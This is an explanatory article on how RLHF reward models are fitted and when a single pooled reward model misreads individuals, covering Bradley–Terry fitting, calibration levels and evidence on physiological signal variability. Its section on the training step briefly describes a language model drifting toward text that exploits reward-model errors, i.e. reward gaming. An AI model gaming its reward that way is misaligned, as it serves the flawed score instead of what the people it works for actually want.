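# Individual differences in feedback signals and when a pooled reward model fails people

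## Feedback signals, reward models and three levels of calibration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good result, such as a clear explanation or a kind reply. It became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of post-training, the steps that turn a raw language model (a program that continues text) into an assistant.

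A *feedback signal* is anything recorded from a person that developers take as evidence of how good that person finds an AI's output, from a judgement such as a choice between two answers to a change in skin conductance. People differ in what they want from an answer and in how they show it. For example, some users tap thumbs-up freely while others never do. Standard practice nonetheless fits a single scoring model, called the *reward model*, to everyone's judgements at once and trains the AI to produce outputs that this model scores more highly.

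### From comparisons to a trained model

After its initial training on internet text, a language model tends to continue a question instead of answering it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling deadline and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through post-training, answered in two sentences.

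Getting from the first behaviour to the second takes three steps. Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample questions and the model learns to imitate them. This teaches the model the form of an answer, but it isn't enough where no single answer is correct, as with tone or tact. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, give these as reasons for the second step.

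In that step, annotators see a question with two answers and pick the better one, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which would have chosen the next word, is replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score for a given question and answer. Developers build it because the last step needs far more scores than people could supply, and a fitted reward model can score answers that nobody has looked at.

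The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong: the reward model is only an approximation, and the language model can drift toward whatever text happens to exploit its errors. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting. The training maximises the average of

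r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the question, y the answer, r the reward model's score, π the language model in training and π₀ the same model as it stood after the first step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and τ sets the price of moving.

Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. It still has the problem of individual differences. Liu and colleagues explain that it uses the same formula for human choice as ordinary RLHF and still has an implicit reward, measured by how much more probable an answer has become than it was before this training.

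RLHF is now one of several post-training methods. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers reward the correct result directly. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent eight-stage recipe from Amazon in which RLHF comes last and handles the open-ended quality that no checker can verify. The team put it last because they see the real risk of gaming in its reward. This stage used scores from a single ready-made open reward model and raised the win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53.0%. Because other stages handle the checkable tasks, much of what remains for the reward model to judge is a matter of taste.

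### The Bradley–Terry formula

To get from picks to scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The prevalent one, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance rises to 73% if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The formula allows for noise, so people sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward, and they do so more often when the two rewards are close.

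Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from the picks. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the gap that makes their picks most probable is ln(73/27), or about 1. Real datasets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair, so the fitting algorithm adjusts the whole network to make the recorded picks across all questions as probable as possible. The loss for each pick is −ln P, where P is the probability the network gave to that pick. If the network sets the gap at 1, the loss is 0.31 for a pick of A and 1.31 for a pick of B.

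Only differences between rewards affect predicted choices. Adding 10 to every score changes none of those choices, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and comparison data alone can't show how one person's 4 relates to another's.

The formula also has a term for each answer but none for the person choosing. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so the probabilities are the same whoever gives the label. Under that assumption, the labels of two people who firmly disagree can't be distinguished from those of one person who can't decide.

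### Kinds of feedback signal

Comparisons are the standard signal partly because ratings are hard to give consistently when there is no other answer to compare against. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that each comparison carries little information, and that a reward model fitted to comparisons can attribute the preference to the wrong feature of the winning answer. Developers take a comparison to show which of two answers is better, a rating to show how good one answer is, and a thumb up or down to show only whether it was good enough.

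All of these signals are explicit, meaning that people give them on purpose. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1–3% of users of a finished product ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and looks for a signal that users give without trying. In the study, 59 crowd workers questioned language models on topics they chose, while a website recorded the position of the mouse and, through the webcam, the point of gaze about ten times a second. The idea is that people spend longer on an answer they like and read more of it. Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, while one that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%.

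That is a real gain, though some of the mouse's value seems incidental to the layout, since people have to move it into the text box to scroll through a long answer. Some workers read steadily to the end, some doubled back partway, and some barely read the answer at all, so a long pause probably doesn't mean the same thing for all of them.

Feedback signals from the body and brain are still at the research stage. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes several recent systems that pass wearable data to language models, but they use it to adapt stress support or sleep advice, not to fit a reward. Fitting a reward requires a view of how the data relate to approval, and the evidence on that is uneven.

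Skin conductance rises when the sympathetic nervous system, which drives the fight-or-flight response, makes the palms sweat. Researchers take it as a sign of arousal, or how stirred a person is, but it doesn't show whether the feeling is pleasant. Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, add that it also responds to novelty, the anticipation of a task and a deep breath. *Modulation of individual and synchronized activities of ankle plantarflexors during quiet standing*, an experiment on standing balance, varied arousal and pleasantness separately. Skin conductance followed arousal (p < 0.001) but showed no significant effect of pleasantness (p = 0.114). A delighted reader and an infuriated one may therefore produce the same trace, so skin conductance alone can't determine whether a reward should be positive or negative.

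Heart rate is an ambiguous measure of liking because a slower heart rate may reflect either dislike or close attention. It tends to speed up for pleasant pictures and slow down for unpleasant ones, according to *What happens to your body during learning with computer-based environments?* But it also slowed in people who watched earthquake and tsunami footage in *Autonomic nervous system reactions to secondary exposure to disaster-related imagery*, which the researchers attributed to close attention. A reward model that treated a slower heart rate as dislike could therefore penalise absorbing answers. Other researchers use the variation in the intervals between beats, which Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* as a rough guide to stress and attention. *The influence of television content on advertisement*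 measured both heart rate and skin conductance because some people respond mainly in one and some mainly in the other.

Feedback signals from brain activity usually come from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) looks for signs of mental effort and of agreement with what the AI has just said. Robotics researchers use error-related potentials, which are brief brain responses to seeing a mistake, as a stand-in for reward.

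*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reading approval directly. Ten people each viewed 130 AI-generated images and marked them satisfactory or not, and the best classifier predicted these judgments from EEG with 80.7% accuracy. The team discarded every trial in which a person's two consecutive judgments disagreed, so the figure applies to clear-cut cases.

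### Pooled, per-group and per-person calibration

A rule must turn each feedback signal into a reward score. *Calibration* here means fitting that rule. Developers can fit one rule for everyone, one for each group or one for each person.

Suppose three people ask an assistant how to sleep better. Ana wants two lines she can act on tonight. Ben wants a full explanation. Carla has slept badly for weeks and wants some comfort before any advice.

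Pooled calibration fits one rule to the signals from all three people and everyone else, without taking into account who gave each signal. The result is a *pooled reward model*, a score r(x, y) that depends only on the question x and the answer y. It ranks the short, the detailed and the comforting reply in the same order for everybody. Only one reply can come first, so at least two of the three people will not have their favourite ranked first.

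Per-group calibration sorts people into groups before fitting, perhaps by country, age or past choices, and fits a separate r_g(x, y) for each group g. This helps Ana if most people in her group like brevity, but it does little for her if the grouping is unrelated to length. Per-person calibration fits a separate r_i(x, y) for each person i. Ana's scores are then based on her own signals, and there may be very few of them.

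The same choice arises with signals from the body. In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) wanted to teach a simulated car caution using people's physical reactions to danger. Four people each drove through a virtual maze for about twenty minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. A neural network learned to predict from the view ahead how much the pulse would shrink, as it does when a person is frightened. They fitted one network to each driver and a fifth to all four together. On a scale from 0 to 1, the individual networks had typical errors between 0.100 and 0.189, and the pooled network had 0.115, slightly below the average of the four. Pooling did not make the predictions worse on average, though the single pooled figure doesn't show which driver the network fits worst. McDuff and Kapoor had also rescaled each recording to run from 0 to 1 before fitting the networks, which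 is already a small per-person calibration.

Zhang and colleagues accept an image whenever the predicted chance of satisfaction reaches 0.5, and they use the same threshold for everyone. By contrast, many systems built on error-related potentials must be calibrated to each user, which *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) criticizes because it makes them hard to scale.

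More data would fix some of a pooled model's mistakes, such as those caused by having too few comparisons about sleep or too many from annotators in a hurry. A *systematic misreading* is an error about a person's preferences that does not shrink as pooled data accumulate. Suppose Ana picks the short reply over the detailed one 88% of the time, and Ben picks the detailed one just as often. If each contributes the same number of picks, the total splits evenly and the fitted reward gap between the replies is zero. More picks in the same proportions would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong about both of them.

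A good overall fit doesn't rule out such errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, construct a case with two equal groups, one of which prefers option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the population's even split perfectly, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests real reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit a particular user. No model tested got more than 76% of the pairs right.

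Not every model should be personal. Ana alone may provide too little data to learn from, and she, Ben and Carla want the same thing on many questions. The first step is to determine when a single reward model stays wrong about someone no matter how much data it has.

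## Differences in baseline, sensitivity, direction and taste

Ana and Ben want different things, so no single ranking of answers suits them both. A reward model can also misread someone whose wishes are ordinary, if that person's signals are not. One rater gives 80 to an answer that a stricter rater, who likes it just as much, gives 60. A simple measurement equation keeps such cases apart:

signal = baseline + sensitivity × value + noise

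value = shared part + personal taste

*Baseline* is the signal a person gives to an average item. Skin conductance, for example, depends on a person's natural tendency to sweat, as *The impact of stress on tournament entry* notes. *Sensitivity* is how much the signal changes when the item's value to that person rises by one unit. *Direction* is the sign of the sensitivity. If it is negative, the signal falls as the person likes the item more.

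The *shared part* is the item's average value across people, and *taste* is one person's departure from that average. Unlike baseline, taste changes from item to item. Someone who scores every answer 10 points above the average rater has a high baseline, while someone who does this only for funny answers has a taste for jokes. *Noise* is whatever changes when the same person responds to the same item again.

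### Four readers and two answers

Suppose four people read the same two answers, A and B, while a sensor records their heart rate. An average answer has a value of 0. The part of an answer's value that people share is +1 for A and −1 for B, so most people prefer A. A typical reader's heart beats 60 times a minute for an average answer and 4 beats faster for each unit of value, so it beats 64 times a minute for A and 56 for B. Each of the four people differs from the typical reader in one respect, and the example leaves out noise.

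| Reader | Baseline | Sensitivity | Value of A, B | Signal for A, B | Standardised signal for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev (high baseline) | 80 | 4 | +1, −1 | 84, 76 | +1, −1 |
| Elif (low sensitivity) | 60 | 1 | +1, −1 | 61, 59 | +1, −1 |
| Femi (reversed signal) | 60 | −4 | +1, −1 | 56, 64 | −1, +1 |
| Greta (opposite taste) | 60 | 4 | −1, +1 | 56, 64 | −1, +1 |

Developers who calibrate on typical readers would convert heart rate to value by subtracting 60 and dividing by 4. This rule gives Dev +6 for A and +4 for B, as if he adored both. It gives Elif +0.25 and −0.25, which is close to indifference. It correctly gives Greta −1 and +1, but it gives Femi the same values, which are the reverse of what he feels.

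Reading Greta's signal correctly doesn't guarantee her the right answers, though, since a pooled reward model would still put A first for her.

### Standardising within a person

The usual remedy for differences in baseline and sensitivity is to rescale each person's signals by that person's own average and spread:

standardised signal = (signal − the person's mean) / the person's standard deviation

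*Human vs Objective Evaluation of Colourisation Performance* (2022) subtracts each person's score for the original photograph from their scores for the recoloured ones, then standardises the results for each person. It does this because one participant may score everything lower than another, and two people who perceive the same difference may report gaps of different sizes. *Time-series analysis for rapid event-related skin conductance responses* also standardises each person's skin conductance recording, because the size of a response depends partly on the skin itself.

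In the example, standardising makes Dev's and Elif's scores identical to the typical reader's. It leaves Femi's and Greta's rankings unchanged, because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number can't reorder them.

*The impact of stress on tournament entry* uses a different correction, dividing by a baseline reading. Dev's 84 is 5% above his baseline, while the typical reader's 64 is 6.7% above theirs. Under the equation used here, dividing would make Dev look less responsive than he is.

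Standardising can also mislead. A person's mean reflects their baseline, but also how much they like the items overall, so someone who actually enjoys every answer more than other people do will look average. The standard deviation reflects sensitivity, but also noise and how strongly the person distinguishes between the items. If somebody finds all the answers about equally good, dividing by a small spread exaggerates their mild preferences. The problem is worse for a *non-responder*, a person whose body shows little or no measurable change in a signal that does change in other people. Almost all of that person's spread is noise, and standardising stretches it to the size of everyone else's reactions.

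*Disruption of Memory Reconsolidation Erases a Fear Memory Trace* avoids this problem by using two versions of the data. The researchers divided each skin response by that person's largest one to test the experiment's average effect, and used the uncorrected responses to study how individuals differed.

For ratings of AI answers, baseline seems to matter much more than sensitivity. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted an offset (baseline) and a slope (sensitivity) to each of 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored language models' answers from 0 to 100. Correcting the offset alone reduced the error in predicting a rater's unseen scores by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for the slope alone. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers a rater preferred stayed at 68.34% with either correction or both, because an offset and a positive slope can't change the order of the predicted scores.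 A term for taste could have changed that order, but Raj's equation doesn't include one.

### Baseline and sensitivity in comparisons

A high baseline distorts comparisons when different people judge different answers. If Dev reads only B and the typical reader reads only A, B wins by 76 to 64, although both readers prefer A. If the same person judges both answers, the baseline appears in both signals and cancels, so the difference is 84 − 76 = 8 for Dev and 64 − 56 = 8 for the typical reader. Sensitivity does not cancel, so Elif's difference is only 2.

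The same thing happens when people choose an answer without a sensor. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the reward gap by a number β, the *rationality parameter*, which can differ between annotators. The larger β is, the more closely a person's choices follow the rewards. The reward gap between A and B is 2, so a reader with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time. If Elif's choices are as muted as her heartbeat, with β = 0.25, she picks A 62% of the time. A model that assumes β = 1 for everybody would infer a gap of 0.5 from her picks, although the true gap is 2. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods also treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback.

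Picks on a single pair can't correct the mistake, because they only let us estimate β times the gap. Using many pairs helps somewhat. If Elif's choices stay close to even on pairs where nearly everyone else agrees, a low β becomes a more plausible explanation than a long run of weak preferences. But a low β can reflect a weak response to value, carelessness, or both. One number per person may also be too crude, since Liu and colleagues point out that the same annotator can be reliable on some types of question and much less reliable on others.

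### Reversed signals and reversed tastes

Femi likes A, and his heart slows when he likes something. Greta likes B, and her heart speeds up when she likes something. Both have a heart rate of 56 for A and 64 for B, and no analysis of those numbers can tell them apart, because flipping the signs of both sensitivity and value leaves their product unchanged. Recording their reactions to a thousand more answers wouldn't help, because flipping the sign of the sensitivity and of every value would fit the recordings equally well.

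In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general form of this. They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. A planner that pursues a reward and an opposite planner that pursues the opposite reward produce exactly the same behaviour. The proof assumes the observer knows that behaviour perfectly, so more data would not help. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The observer needs a further assumption to tell the two apart. Armstrong and Mindermann accept other ambiguities, such as a constant added to the reward or a positive multiplier, because these don't change the order of preference.

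With feedback signals, the outside assumption can be modest. Researchers can ask the two readers which answer they prefer. Femi names A and Greta names B, which settles the question if they are honest. Researchers can also use items whose value to the person is already clear, such as an answer that fixes the fault they asked about and one that ignores it. Femi's heart slows for the useful answer and Greta's speeds up. The value must be clear for that particular person. If the researchers used answers that most people like, including A, they would record Greta's signal as reversed when only her taste is unusual.

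The best-known candidates for a real Femi come from fear-learning experiments, in which people see a picture that precedes a shock or a loud tone. *Neuropsychobiology of fear-induced bradycardia in humans* reviews several that sort participants into "accelerators" and "decelerators". In one study, researchers told 20 people about the pairing, and the warning picture sped up some hearts and slowed others. The evidence for a fixed personal trait is weaker than the labels suggest. The researchers formed the groups from those same heart responses, which will produce a faster and a slower group in almost any sample. Another study sorted 73 people beforehand by their reaction to an unexpected unpleasant stimulus, and the accelerators were the ones whose hearts slowed at the warning picture. The heart also usually slows, briefly speeds up and then slows again, so the measured direction can depend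 on which seconds the researchers analyse.

Completely opposite taste also seems rare. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, 80% of participants gave beauty ratings that correlated between 0.2 and 0.5 with other people's. Only 5% had correlations below 0.2, some of them negative. After a correction that pulls unusual slopes toward the average, Raj found one PRISM rater with a negative slope, and it was only slightly negative. That rater may have had opposite taste or may have used the scale in reverse.

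It is therefore unremarkable that Greta disagrees about one pair of answers, though it would be strange if she disagreed about everything. If someone's heart rate moves in the opposite direction from the crowd's on nearly every item, a reversed signal is probably the first thing to suspect. That guess assumes reversed signals are more common than opposite tastes, though, and asking the person a few direct questions would be a better basis for calibration.

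### Splitting the variation

*Generalizability theory* is a statistical method for estimating how much of the variation in a set of measurements comes from each source. Researchers have the same people respond to the same items on more than one occasion, then divide the total variance among persons, items, occasions and their interactions. The person × item interaction is large when different people respond strongly to different items.

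Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used it to put numbers on taste. Ninety-five women each rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and did so again a week later. About half of them rated by their own taste, with these results:

| Source of variation | What it mainly reflects | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
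| Item | Shared part of value | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Person × item | Personal taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Person | Baseline | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Differences between the two sessions made up the rest, less than 2%. The second session was still essential for separating taste from noise in the art ratings. With only one session, the two would have been combined into a single 69%, about a third of it noise. Something similar seems to hold for AI answers. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), scores for the same answer varied more between people than when one person scored it twice.

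The labels in the table's second column need some caution. The person component may come from different uses of the scale or from real differences in how much people enjoy art. Leder and colleagues calculate that private taste accounts for 74% for art if the component reflects only scale use, and 79% if it reflects real enjoyment. The person × item component isn't pure taste either. If one person uses a wider range of the scale than another, the gap between their scores varies from item to item, and the analysis counts this as interaction. It would also count reversed signals as interaction.

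Once researchers have estimated the components, they can work out how many items and sessions a reliable measurement needs. Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond classical metrics*, a tutorial on body and brain signals, call the estimation a G study and the planning a D study. For a person's average signal, the reliability, from 0 to 1, is

P / (P + PI/n + PO/m + E/(n × m))

where P is the variance between persons, PI and PO are the person × item and person × occasion variances, E is the remaining error, n is the number of items and m the number of occasions. Take invented values of 4, 8, 2 and 24. Twenty items in one session give a reliability of 0.53. Two hundred items in one session raise it only to 0.65, because more items can't average out the kind of day the person was having. Twenty items in each of four sessions give 0.77 with fewer than half as many trials.

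A study with only one session can't estimate PO. Rocha and colleagues call this a hidden facet. A passing mood looks like a stable trait, so reliability is overestimated.

The formula also treats person × item variation as error, which makes sense for researchers measuring each person's general level. But a developer fitting personal rewards wants that variation, because it contains the person's taste. A signal could therefore score well on this formula and reveal nothing about which of two answers someone prefers.

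### The reliability paradox

People name the colour of blue ink more slowly when the ink spells "red" than when it spells "blue". *Reliability and statistical power* uses this, the Stroop effect, to illustrate the *reliability paradox*, which is that a task can show a strong average effect and still measure individuals badly. In one large replication project, every laboratory that tried to reproduce the effect succeeded.

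Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven such tasks in two sessions three weeks apart, and checked whether those with large effects in the first session had them again in the second. The reliability of the Stroop effect, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.60 in one group of students and 0.66 in another. For the flanker effect, a delay in judging which way an arrow points when its neighbours point the other way, it was 0.40 and 0.57. People also respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that compose it, an effect that was robust in both sessions but had a reliability of 0.

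This happens because variation between people raises reliability but weakens a test of the average effect. Reliability is the share of the total variance that lies between people. Suppose 50 readers' hearts truly beat 8 beats a minute faster for A than for B on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between readers, and noise adds a standard deviation of 2. The average effect is then about 25 standard errors above zero. But the reliability is only 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so a second session would put the readers in a largely different order.

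Subtracting one measurement from another often makes this worse. In the first group of students, reaction times had a reliability of 0.74 when the neighbouring arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between them had a reliability of only 0.40. Subtraction removes each person's general speed, just as a comparison removes Dev's high baseline, but it keeps the noise from both measurements. The remaining variation between people may be small compared with that noise. So a bodily signal that distinguishes good answers from bad ones across a group may still be an unreliable measure of any one person's sensitivity.

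Fitting groups instead of individuals doesn't avoid the problem of low reliability. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that low reliability also shrinks the differences researchers observe between groups, and criticises several studies for suggesting that it doesn't matter in group comparisons. Better tasks can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* added a manipulation that encourages people to process the conflicting information, and obtained reliable estimates for individuals in under 100 trials per task, compared with the 720 trials in Hedge and colleagues' flanker task.

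## How far brain and body signals differ between people

Elif and Femi are invented examples. Elif's heart barely reacts to an answer she likes, while Femi's slows for one he likes. A rule fitted to typical readers misjudges both, so it matters how many real people resemble them. Most of the evidence comes from research on fear, stress and emotion. It bears only indirectly on approval, but it covers many more people than the few experiments that have used brain or body signals to train an AI.

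### People with no measurable response

Non-responders are an extreme case of Elif's low sensitivity. Researchers who study fear learning encounter them regularly. Their experiments usually include one picture that warns of a shock or other unpleasant event and one that is safe, so people who have learned the difference should sweat more at the warning picture. In some participants skin conductance hardly changes, and many laboratories drop these participants from the analysis.

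The number of non-responders depends on how they are defined. Lonsdorf, Klingelhöfer-Jens and colleagues (2019), in *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions*, reviewed six months of publications and found that 16 out of 50 excluded non-responders. Those 16 removed between 0% and 14% of their participants. Some laboratories required a change of 0.01 microsiemens (a unit of skin conductance) and others 0.05. Some looked at responses to the pictures and others at responses to the unpleasant event, and they disagreed about how many trials had to contain a response. A person whose responses peak at 0.03 microsiemens therefore counts as a responder under the lower threshold but not the higher one. A paragraph about sleep is a much milder stimulus than a shock, so a developer who applied the same thresholds to people reading answers would probably exclude a larger share of them.

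Laboratories also exclude "non-learners", whose skin responds, but no more strongly to the warning picture than to the other picture. These definitions are even less settled. Eleven publications used eleven different ones and removed between 2% and 74% of participants, though the highest figure includes some non-responders. When Lonsdorf and colleagues applied the strictest cutoff to a dataset of 116 people, it removed 76.7% of them based on the raw signal and 52.6% after each person's responses were rescaled. A fixed cutoff in raw units favours people who sweat a lot. If the two responses must differ by at least 0.1, someone with responses of 0.4 and 0.1 passes while someone with 0.04 and 0.01 fails, although both respond four times as strongly to the warning picture.

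People can have feelings that a measured signal doesn't show. In the same dataset, people whose skin conductance did not differ between the warning picture and the safe one, or was higher for the safe one, still reported much more fear of the warning picture. A reward model that took their skin conductance as a sign of indifference would be wrong about them.

Discarding such people also makes the remaining sample calmer than the population, which a developer who only means to remove noise may not realize. In another dataset, of 268 people, participants with smaller differences in skin conductance tended to be more anxious. The 88 with the largest differences averaged 36.6 on a standard anxiety questionnaire, compared with 40.5 for the 89 whose differences were in the wrong direction.

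### Do similar feelings produce similar bodily responses?

Anyone who fits a reward model to a person's bodily signals assumes that similar feelings show up as similar signals. Psychologists disagree about whether they do.

According to the *fingerprint hypothesis*, events that feel alike produce similar changes in the body. Its defenders allow for some variation, but they expect a characteristic pattern to appear often, in different people and situations, and only rarely when people feel something else. According to the *populations hypothesis*, variation is normal. In *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020) compare an emotion to a species as Darwin understood it, a collection of varied individuals whose average member need not exist. An angry person may shout and wave their arms or may brood in silence,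 and the heart has to support whichever the situation calls for.

Decades of averaged results support the fingerprint hypothesis. Skin conductance responses are larger for arousing pictures than for neutral ones. The startle blink, a reflex that a sudden noise can trigger, is stronger while people look at something unpleasant and weaker while they look at something pleasant.

In *Intraindividual Variability Matters*, Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026) checked whether such averages describe individual people. They reanalysed two datasets, of 695 and 64 people, in which participants looked at emotional pictures and rated how they felt. The skin conductance analysis covered 483 people from the larger dataset. The researchers ordered the trials from least to most arousing, measured how similar the skin responses were for every pair of trials, and compared the results with two idealised patterns.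 In the fingerprint pattern, trials with close ratings have similar responses everywhere on the scale. In the other pattern, which partly fits the populations hypothesis, responses to calm trials resemble one another but responses to arousing trials all differ.

The outcome depended on when they averaged. When they averaged the skin responses across people before computing similarities, the result correlated 0.55 with the fingerprint pattern and about zero with the pattern in which arousing trials differ. When they computed each person's similarities first and then averaged those, the result correlated 0.62 with the pattern in which arousing trials differ, and the correlation with the fingerprint pattern disappeared once they removed the overlap between the two patterns.

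They compared both averages with each person's own data. The correlation was 0.001 when they had averaged the responses first and 0.054 when they had kept each person's pattern intact. So the smooth fingerprint curve seems to be a product of averaging that hardly anyone in the sample shows.

This favours the populations hypothesis only slightly, since 0.054 is also a tiny correlation. The correlation between people's own ratings and their skin responses was no stronger, at 0.048 even under the better-fitting pattern. Koppold and colleagues acknowledge that part of the result may be arithmetic, because calm pictures produce responses near zero, and these can't differ much from each other. In the smaller dataset, the skin-conductance finding held up for pictures, sounds and imagined scenes. The corresponding finding for the startle blink held up only partly for sounds, and not for pictures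 or imagined scenes.

In *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023) recorded pupil size, skin conductance and heart rate while 51 volunteers looked at 56 emotional photographs for six seconds each and rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. All three signals followed the ratings to some degree. Pupils widened with the intensity of the feeling, even after the researchers allowed for the brightness of the photograph, and hearts slowed more for unpleasant photographs.

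These links were modest and varied a great deal between people. In the group as a whole, pupil size tracked intensity more closely when the feeling was pleasant, but in some participants the opposite was true. Researchers often use pupil size and skin conductance interchangeably as measures of arousal, but the two did not predict each other from one photograph to the next.

Cuve and colleagues then looked for a few dimensions that would summarise the bodily signals and the ratings together. One explained 29% of the variation and combined bodily signals with ratings. Another explained 25% and was almost purely bodily (ratings contributed less than 1%). The researchers suggest that it reflects the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or significant. A classifier that used both dimensions to tell whether a photograph was negative, neutral or positive was right 50% of the time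 on new data, compared with 33% for guessing. The 50% figure overstates how well bodily signals alone predict the category, because the dimensions are partly based on participants' ratings.

Photographs in a laboratory may produce only faint emotions, so Hoemann and colleagues followed 52 people through their daily lives. Participants wore heart and movement sensors for eight hours a day on about 14 days. Whenever a participant's heart rhythm changed sharply while they were sitting or standing still, a phone app asked how they felt. For each of the 46 people with enough clean recordings, an algorithm grouped the episodes by six measures of heart activity, without using the reported feelings.

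The study found between three and eight recurring patterns per person, and these were almost unrelated to what the person reported feeling. Only two of the 46 people reported different levels of pleasantness for different patterns, and only four reported different levels of arousal, about as many as expected by chance. The pattern that recurred most often across people was associated with the words "happy", "calm", "annoyed" and "bored". The patterns did differ clearly in posture.

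The design is limited because the participants were mostly students, often in class or at a desk, and all six measures concerned the heart. An algorithm that groups episodes by their largest differences will also pick up whatever affects the heart most, so feelings could have a weak effect without forming a separate group. Still, a strong heart pattern specific to a feeling should have been visible in such uniform conditions, and the study found none.

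As with the reliability paradox, a signal with a clear average effect may still not be useful for one person. Recordings of a hundred readers can probably show whether an answer affects readers on average, but getting a usable signal from one reader would take many repetitions, and an AI rarely gives the same person the same answer twice.

### Decoding a person the model has never seen

A *decoder* is a program that infers a person's state from their recorded signals. The natural way to check whether it works for a new user is a leave-one-subject-out test, which trains the decoder on everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person.

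In *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, Oliver and Dakshit (2025) compared this test with an easier one in which the same people supplied both the training and test data. They used chest-sensor recordings of 15 people in three conditions (neutral, stressed and amused), cut into one-second windows, and trained a separate decoder on each of eight channels. The decoders averaged 72.1% accuracy on people they had not seen and 99.9% on the easier test.

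The 28-percentage-point gain overstates the benefit of personal calibration, because the higher accuracy figure is inflated. Each person took part in a single session, so the training and test windows came from the same afternoon, with the same electrodes in the same places, and some test windows directly followed training windows. Under these conditions, a decoder can do well by recognising a stretch of the recording rather than detecting stress. Skin temperature barely changes from one second to the next, and the temperature decoder gained the most, going from 55.0% to 99.9%. Decoders that used only an accelerometer, which measures movement, also exceeded 99.7%, though stress is unlikely to show so perfectly in how a person's chest moves. Oliver and Dakshit warn that the design can't separate personalisation from effects of time and session. A fair test would calibrate on one day and test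 on another.

The 72.1% may also overstate how well the decoder tells the conditions apart, because a decoder can raise this score by naming the most common condition. Recall is the share of a condition's windows that the decoder identifies. Averaged over the three conditions, it was only about 55% across the channels. For temperature it was 34%, about what guessing would give.

Such averages also hide large differences between people. *Synheart Capacity* (Debele, Ademtew and Goytom, 2026), a preprint from the company Synheart AI, used heart and skin-conductance data from 21 people doing office work under three conditions: undisturbed, with frequent interruptions, and under time pressure. Its decoder classified stress and mental effort separately as high or low. In a leave-one-subject-out test, it averaged 70.0% for stress and 72.2% for effort, with chance at 50%.

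Accuracy over the two tasks averaged 98% for the easiest person to decode and 45% for the hardest, whose accuracy on effort alone was 35%. Six of the 21 people averaged below 60%. A product with the advertised accuracy of about 71% would therefore work almost perfectly for one user and be nearly useless for several others, and users could not tell from the average how well it would work for them.

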